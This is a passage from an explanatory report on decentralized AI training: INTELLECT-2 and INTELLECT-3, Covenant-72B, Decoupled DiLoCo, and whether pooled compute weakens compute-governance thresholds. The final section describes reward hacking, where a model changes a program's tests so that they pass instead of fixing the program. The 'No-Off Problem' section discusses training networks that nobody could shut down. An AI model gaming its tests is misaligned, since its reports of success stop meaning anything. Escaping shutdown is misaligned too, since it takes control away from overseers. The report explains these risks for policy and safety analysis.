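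The workers end up with exactly the same weights as if they had downloaded the whole file. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this method reduced each update from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes. The same 100-fold reduction would have cut INTELLECT-2's 14-minute transfer to under ten seconds, although Miahi and Belilovsky did not test models that large. A new worker would still have to download the full file once.

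Differences between the workers' models and the trainer's also cause problems. A worker that uses a different GPU, lower numerical precision or older weights chooses tokens with slightly different probabilities than the trainer's model would. Training on its answers pulls the model toward the worker's version, and this made training collapse in some of Fanucci and El Hassani's experiments.

The usual corrections compare the probabilities that the training and rollout software assign to each token. INTELLECT-3 used one of these corrections because the probabilities did not fully match, even in a single cluster. It ignored any token whose training probability was less than half, or more than five times, its rollout probability. The company can trust both probabilities in its own cluster, but an outside worker would report the rollout probability itself and could falsify it.

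Fanucci and El Hassani avoid this by fixing the randomness in advance. Normally a model picks each token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen. In their method, a coordinator sets a random number for every possible token at every position. The worker adds these numbers to its model's scores and picks the token with the highest total. The trainer then repeats the calculation with its own model and the same random numbers. Where the two picks differ, it trains on its own pick. Workers whose picks differ too often are probably running a heavily compressed model, so the trainer rejects their answers.

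They tested this in October and November 2026 on Reliquary, an open network that pays people for computing. Over 11 days, 161 outside accounts supplied rollouts for a 9-billion-parameter model, while a single machine with eight GPUs trained it. The trainer replaced only 1.21% of the tokens. Scores rose on all eight benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, the score rose from 17.3% to 43.6%. Some of the training tasks resembled the test tasks, and the starting model had more room to improve than QwQ-32B because it had learned only from worked examples. Even so, the size of these gains suggests that outside workers were not the main reason INTELLECT-2 improved so little.

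### The Environments Hub and INTELLECT-3's results

Although INTELLECT-3 used no outside GPUs, Prime Intellect invited outsiders to contribute training tasks. Its Environments Hub stores each environment as a separate software package, so contributors can add a task without understanding the training software. The Hub had more than 500 environments when INTELLECT-3 was released, but the model used only a small fraction of them. Prime Intellect had published the main ones itself, often with problems from other researchers' datasets. They covered math, programming, science, logic, web research and software engineering.

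Senghaas and colleagues compared the finished model with other open-weight models:

| Benchmark | INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air | GLM-4.5 | GLM-4.6 | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 90.8 | 84.6 | 85.8 | 92.0 | 83.2 | 88.1 | 75.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 88.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 | 90.3 | 73.4 | 84.7 | 77.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 69.3 | 61.5 | 64.5 | 73.0 | 62.5 | 71.6 | 69.9 |
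| GPQA Diamond | 74.4 | 73.3 | 77.0 | 78.8 | 77.5 | 81.4 | 77.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.6 | 13.3 | 14.8 | 13.3 | 15.9 | 17.9 | 10.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 81.9 | 73.9 | 83.5 | 83.1 | 75.3 | 84.6 | 67.1 |

GLM-4.5-Air, Z.ai's own post-trained version of the same base model, is the most informative comparison. INTELLECT-3 beat it on every test, by six points or more in math and programming but by only about one point on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Prime Intellect's post-training was therefore better than Z.ai's on these benchmarks, but the comparison does not separate the effects of RL and the worked examples.

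The technical report also describes INTELLECT-3 as ahead of open models of similar size "across the board", but in its own table, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored higher on LiveCodeBench and GPQA Diamond.

Scores were still rising when the RL stage ended, and Prime Intellect continued training. *INTELLECT-3.1* describes the resulting model, which is the same size but had further RL on math, programming, software engineering and tool use. Nvidia also lists the company as a partner in a larger centralized project, Trinity Large, an open model that Arcee AI trained on 2,048 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra GPUs.

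By late 2026, much smaller open-weight models had caught up with INTELLECT-3 on several tests. Fanucci and El Hassani measured Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, which has less than a tenth as many parameters, at 86.2 on AIME 2025, 80.3 on MMLU-Pro and 81.6 on GPQA Diamond, but only 57.0 on LiveCodeBench. All these comparisons are approximate because test conditions differed.

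## Can decentralized training reach the frontier, and would it weaken compute governance?

INTELLECT-1 showed that machines on three continents can pretrain a language model together, but it was far smaller than the models the largest companies were training. In December 2025, Epoch AI compared the largest decentralized pretraining runs with the frontier, meaning the largest runs by any developer. The decentralized runs were INTELLECT-1, Pluralis Research's 8-billion-parameter model, and Nous Research's 40-billion-parameter model, Consilience. They used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4.

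However, decentralized runs had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs were growing 5-fold. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold every year, and a 1,000-fold gap would close in about five years. Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, which fits a gap of about 2,000-fold.

### Who would supply the chips?

Epoch AI doubts that the growth will last that long, because larger models need much more computation, not because networks are slow. If nodes exchanged full updates after every step over a typical home connection, training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years. But methods such as DiLoCo, which let nodes work alone for many steps, already avoid most of this traffic. Epoch AI estimates that stronger compression would have let INTELLECT-1's network handle a model eight times larger. Such a model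 would also need about eight times as much text, so training it would take 64 times as much computation.

Finding that much computing power is harder. The largest volunteer computing effort so far, Folding@home, simulates proteins on volunteers' computers and peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A 100-day training run at that speed would total about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to GPT-4 but too little for a frontier model in 2025. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) notes that protein simulation and AI training use chips differently, so even this total overstates what the network could contribute to training.

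Bitcoin is a more encouraging example because it pays the people who contribute machines. Epoch AI values the network's equipment at about $30 billion, which would buy roughly one gigawatt of AI data center, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Alexander Long of Pluralis is more optimistic in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) because he measures Bitcoin by its electricity use. He puts it at about 17 gigawatts in 2022, compared with 0.24 gigawatts for the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024. Epoch AI's measure is more useful because Bitcoin's machines cannot train AI models. Contributors would have to buy new chips, and AI chips cost far more per watt.

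From these two examples, Epoch AI concludes that decentralized runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold, which it says would sustain the current growth rate for three to six years. But at that rate, 20-fold a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years. Frontier runs would grow about 100-fold in that time, so decentralized runs would still be about 20 times smaller. Epoch AI also does not expect them to catch up this decade.

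They would also get less out of each chip. Epoch AI estimates that going from one node to eight wastes a third of the computing power. If every further eightfold increase wasted a third of what remained, 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much computation as a single cluster. This is a rough extrapolation, since the underlying experiments used no more than eight nodes.

### Covenant-72B and Decoupled DiLoCo

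The company Covenant AI trained a much larger decentralized model, Covenant-72B, on its Templar network and described it in March 2026. The model has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. Lidin and colleagues call it the largest run of its kind, although its compute is within the range that Epoch AI gave for earlier runs. An eightfold increase in the 16 months after INTELLECT-1 is about fivefold a year, which only matches the growth rate at the frontier. Two runs cannot establish a trend, but these two give no sign that the gap was closing.

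Covenant-72B did use its network much more efficiently than INTELLECT-1. For every 4,096 changes to the weights, a participant sent only the 64 largest, each with 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position. That is 896 bits instead of the 131,072 needed to send every change as a 32-bit number, a 146-fold reduction. The participant recorded what it left out and added most of it to the next round's changes. Participants shared changes every 30 steps instead of after every step, so the total reduction was about 4,400-fold, compared with 400-fold for INTELLECT-1. Sharing took 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of computing.

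Unlike INTELLECT-1, the run was permissionless. A validator checked whether each participant's update improved the model's predictions on small samples of text. If an update helped more with random text than with the participant's assigned text, it received a negative score, because the participant might have copied it. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, averaging 17 per round. Each needed at least eight B200s, a newer generation of Nvidia data-center GPUs, so few people could have joined from home.

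The finished model scored 67.1 on MMLU and 80.6 on HellaSwag, compared with 65.6 and 84.3 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. The training data also differed, so the scores do not isolate the effect of decentralization, but they are far closer to those of a centralized model than INTELLECT-1's were. However, LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023 and was well behind the frontier by 2026.

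Google's latest work mainly benefits companies that already own many data centers. In the original DiLoCo, every group of chips had to wait for the slowest one before sharing. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) lets the groups continue without waiting. A central program collects parts of the model from whichever groups are ready, allows a short grace period for slower ones, and gives more weight to those that have processed more text. If a group fails, the others keep training and the failed group catches up later.

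The team simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so one failed about every 26 seconds. With eight groups, the system did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can continue without failed chips. A 5-billion-parameter model did equally well on text benchmarks with either method. The real experiments used only thousands of chips and models of up to 9 billion parameters.

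Google also tested adding spare chips during a run. Quadrupling the number of groups for half of the computation cut training time by 38%. All the chips belonged to Google, so this was distributed rather than decentralized training. Kryś and colleagues expect large companies to quickly adopt any useful advance in decentralized training, which would also move the frontier further ahead.

### Why regulators look for large data centers

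Compute governance depends on computing power being hard to hide. The largest training runs draw well over 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households, according to Kryś and colleagues. Only a few companies can build data centers on that scale. A government can locate the buildings, find out who bought the chips and ask the owners who is using the chips. The amount of computation used to train a model also gives lawmakers a rough idea of its capabilities before anyone has tested it.

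The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. Both thresholds are far above the decentralized runs:

| Run | Training computation | Compared with the EU threshold | Compared with the California threshold |
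|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² FLOP | About 170 times smaller | About 1,700 times smaller |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | About 21 times smaller | About 210 times smaller |

Both laws remain in place. The EU amended its law in 2026, and European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2028 as the year it takes full effect. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports delays to the rules for high-risk AI systems, but not to the rules for general-purpose models, which the EU began enforcing that August. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control.

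Under SB 53, a developer above the threshold must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. If its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework and follow it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Prime Intellect's revenue is well below that, so it would not have these extra duties even if it trained a model above the threshold. New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the California law into practice.

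California may soon rely less on the threshold. A state agency must review the law's definitions by January 1, 2027. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, independent checks during training and a power to order emergency shutdowns. If adopted, the baseline standards could apply to Prime Intellect whatever the size of its models.

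### Would large training runs become harder to find?

Kryś and colleagues warn that methods like DiLoCo could make large training runs harder to detect, because the chips no longer have to be in one place with very fast connections. They also expect decentralized training to put advanced capabilities in more hands. But they think export controls on chips should remain useful, because developers still need just as many chips. They write that governments may not need to intervene at all if decentralized models stay well behind the frontier and defenses improve.

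Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, argued in 2024 in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that compute thresholds were failing anyway. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more small companies. If lawmakers raise it, they miss smaller models that have become just as capable. Ball's example was that models with only 8 billion parameters matched GPT-4 on key benchmarks within 18 months. Reasoning models also improve when they use more computation on each answer, which a training threshold does not count. Decentralized training could then make it harder for the state to see how large a training run is.

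SB 53's revenue test and yearly reviews address some of these objections, but training computation would remain an imprecise measure of capability even if a review changed the threshold. Ball accepted thresholds as a temporary way to identify the few largest developers. He wanted governments to prepare society for capable AI rather than assume they could control its development.

In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz saw less reason for alarm. Only about a dozen companies own enough data-center capacity for frontier training, even when they spread the training over several sites. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers know which customers rent large amounts of computing power. This argument is strongest for distributed training, where one company controls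 all the sites. A pooled network has many more owners to track, but it would still need very many advanced chips to reach the frontier.

Transformer's article also warned that reinforcement learning could make decentralized training more feasible because it needs less communication between chips. INTELLECT-2 has since supported that point, as outside machines did most of the computing. But its training cluster was still centralized, and its base model came from a large company. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) treats the concern as real and recommends countermeasures such as tracking chips and setting thresholds for clusters.

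### Is concentration the greater danger?

Prime Intellect's plan for jointly owned models reflects its founders' fear that a few companies and states would control the most capable AI. Long makes a similar argument about AI tutors. If schools around the world relied on a few companies' models, those companies would influence what students learn about politics and economics, including about monopolies. Smaller countries would have little say in the design of models that their citizens use every day. Kryś and colleagues add that decentralized training could protect privacy, since people could help train a model on their own data without giving that data to a company.

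So far, pooling has done little to reduce concentration. Covenant-72B is roughly as good as a model that Meta released in 2023, and its participants needed expensive data-center hardware. Long concedes that people with more computing power would still have more influence in a pooled network. Developers such as Alibaba and Z.ai have probably spread access more widely by publishing the weights of stronger models, though users then depend on those companies to keep publishing.

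### Could anyone switch it off?

A government can order a company to stop a training run in its data center. In a fully peer-to-peer network, where no organization assigns the work or combines the results, there would be nobody to receive the order. Long calls this the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the main risk of his own proposal, in which contributors would own shares of a model and earn money from its use. The model would keep running as long as enough machines stayed online, and the owners would have a financial reason to leave them on.

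Even so, Long argues that decentralization would lower the overall risk. Anyone could inspect the training data and the model's design, and many owners would have to agree to change the model. No participant could obtain the full weights, so nobody could remove the safeguards from a private copy. Companies would also have less reason to race, because the pooled network would have more computing power than any of them.

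The last claim requires a network far larger than Epoch AI considers likely. The safeguard argument depends on keeping the weights secret, but Prime Intellect publishes them. Inspection and joint control could reduce some risks, but profit-seeking owners might still vote for a dangerous change. Long also has a stake in the answer because Pluralis develops this kind of network.

The runs described here had points of control. Prime Intellect could have stopped INTELLECT-2 by shutting down its central training cluster. Covenant-72B relied on a validator to choose each round's updates and on Cloudflare, a large internet company, for storage. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet built a fully decentralized training system, although some developers were aiming for one.

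### Where a model is trained and who can download it

Discussions of decentralized training often merge two separate choices: where to train a model and whether to publish its weights. All four combinations are possible:

| | Published weights | Unpublished weights |
|---|---|---|
| One developer's own or rented data centers | LLaMA-2-70B, INTELLECT-3 | GPT-4.5 |
| Machines with many independent owners | INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B | Long's proposed network |

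Once a developer has published the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can copy the model, run it or train away its safeguards, whether it came from a single data center or a pooled network. Stopping the original training cluster does not affect the copies. But running a large model for many users still takes a lot of specialized hardware, so governments keep some influence over its use.

Most of the abilities of INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3 come from their base models, which Alibaba and Z.ai had pretrained. Because the weights were already public, a ban on decentralized pretraining would not have prevented either release. INTELLECT-2's own training added little. Kryś and colleagues cite a later benchmark study in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than its base model, though they could not tell whether decentralization was the cause.

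Decentralized pretraining would matter more for the spread of AI capabilities if companies stopped publishing strong base models. Networks of pooled computers would then be one of the few remaining sources of new open models, and how far they lagged behind the frontier would limit what those models could do.

### Safety testing and reward hacking

A developer cannot recall published weights, so it has to find dangerous behavior before release. The benchmarks discussed above do not measure how the three INTELLECT models respond to dangerous requests. A good score on graduate-level science questions, for example, does not show whether a model would refuse to help someone build a weapon.

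Prime Intellect's security work protects the training process. TOPLOC detects workers who run the wrong model, and INTELLECT-3's sandboxes isolated the code that the model wrote during training, but neither makes the finished model safer for the public.

On May 20, 2026, Prime Intellect published the research post *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints*. Reward hacking happens when a model learns to get high scores without doing the task as intended, for instance by changing a program's tests instead of fixing the program. The problem is especially relevant to Lab because customers supply their own scoring rules, and if those rules contain a mistake, training strengthens behavior that exploits it.
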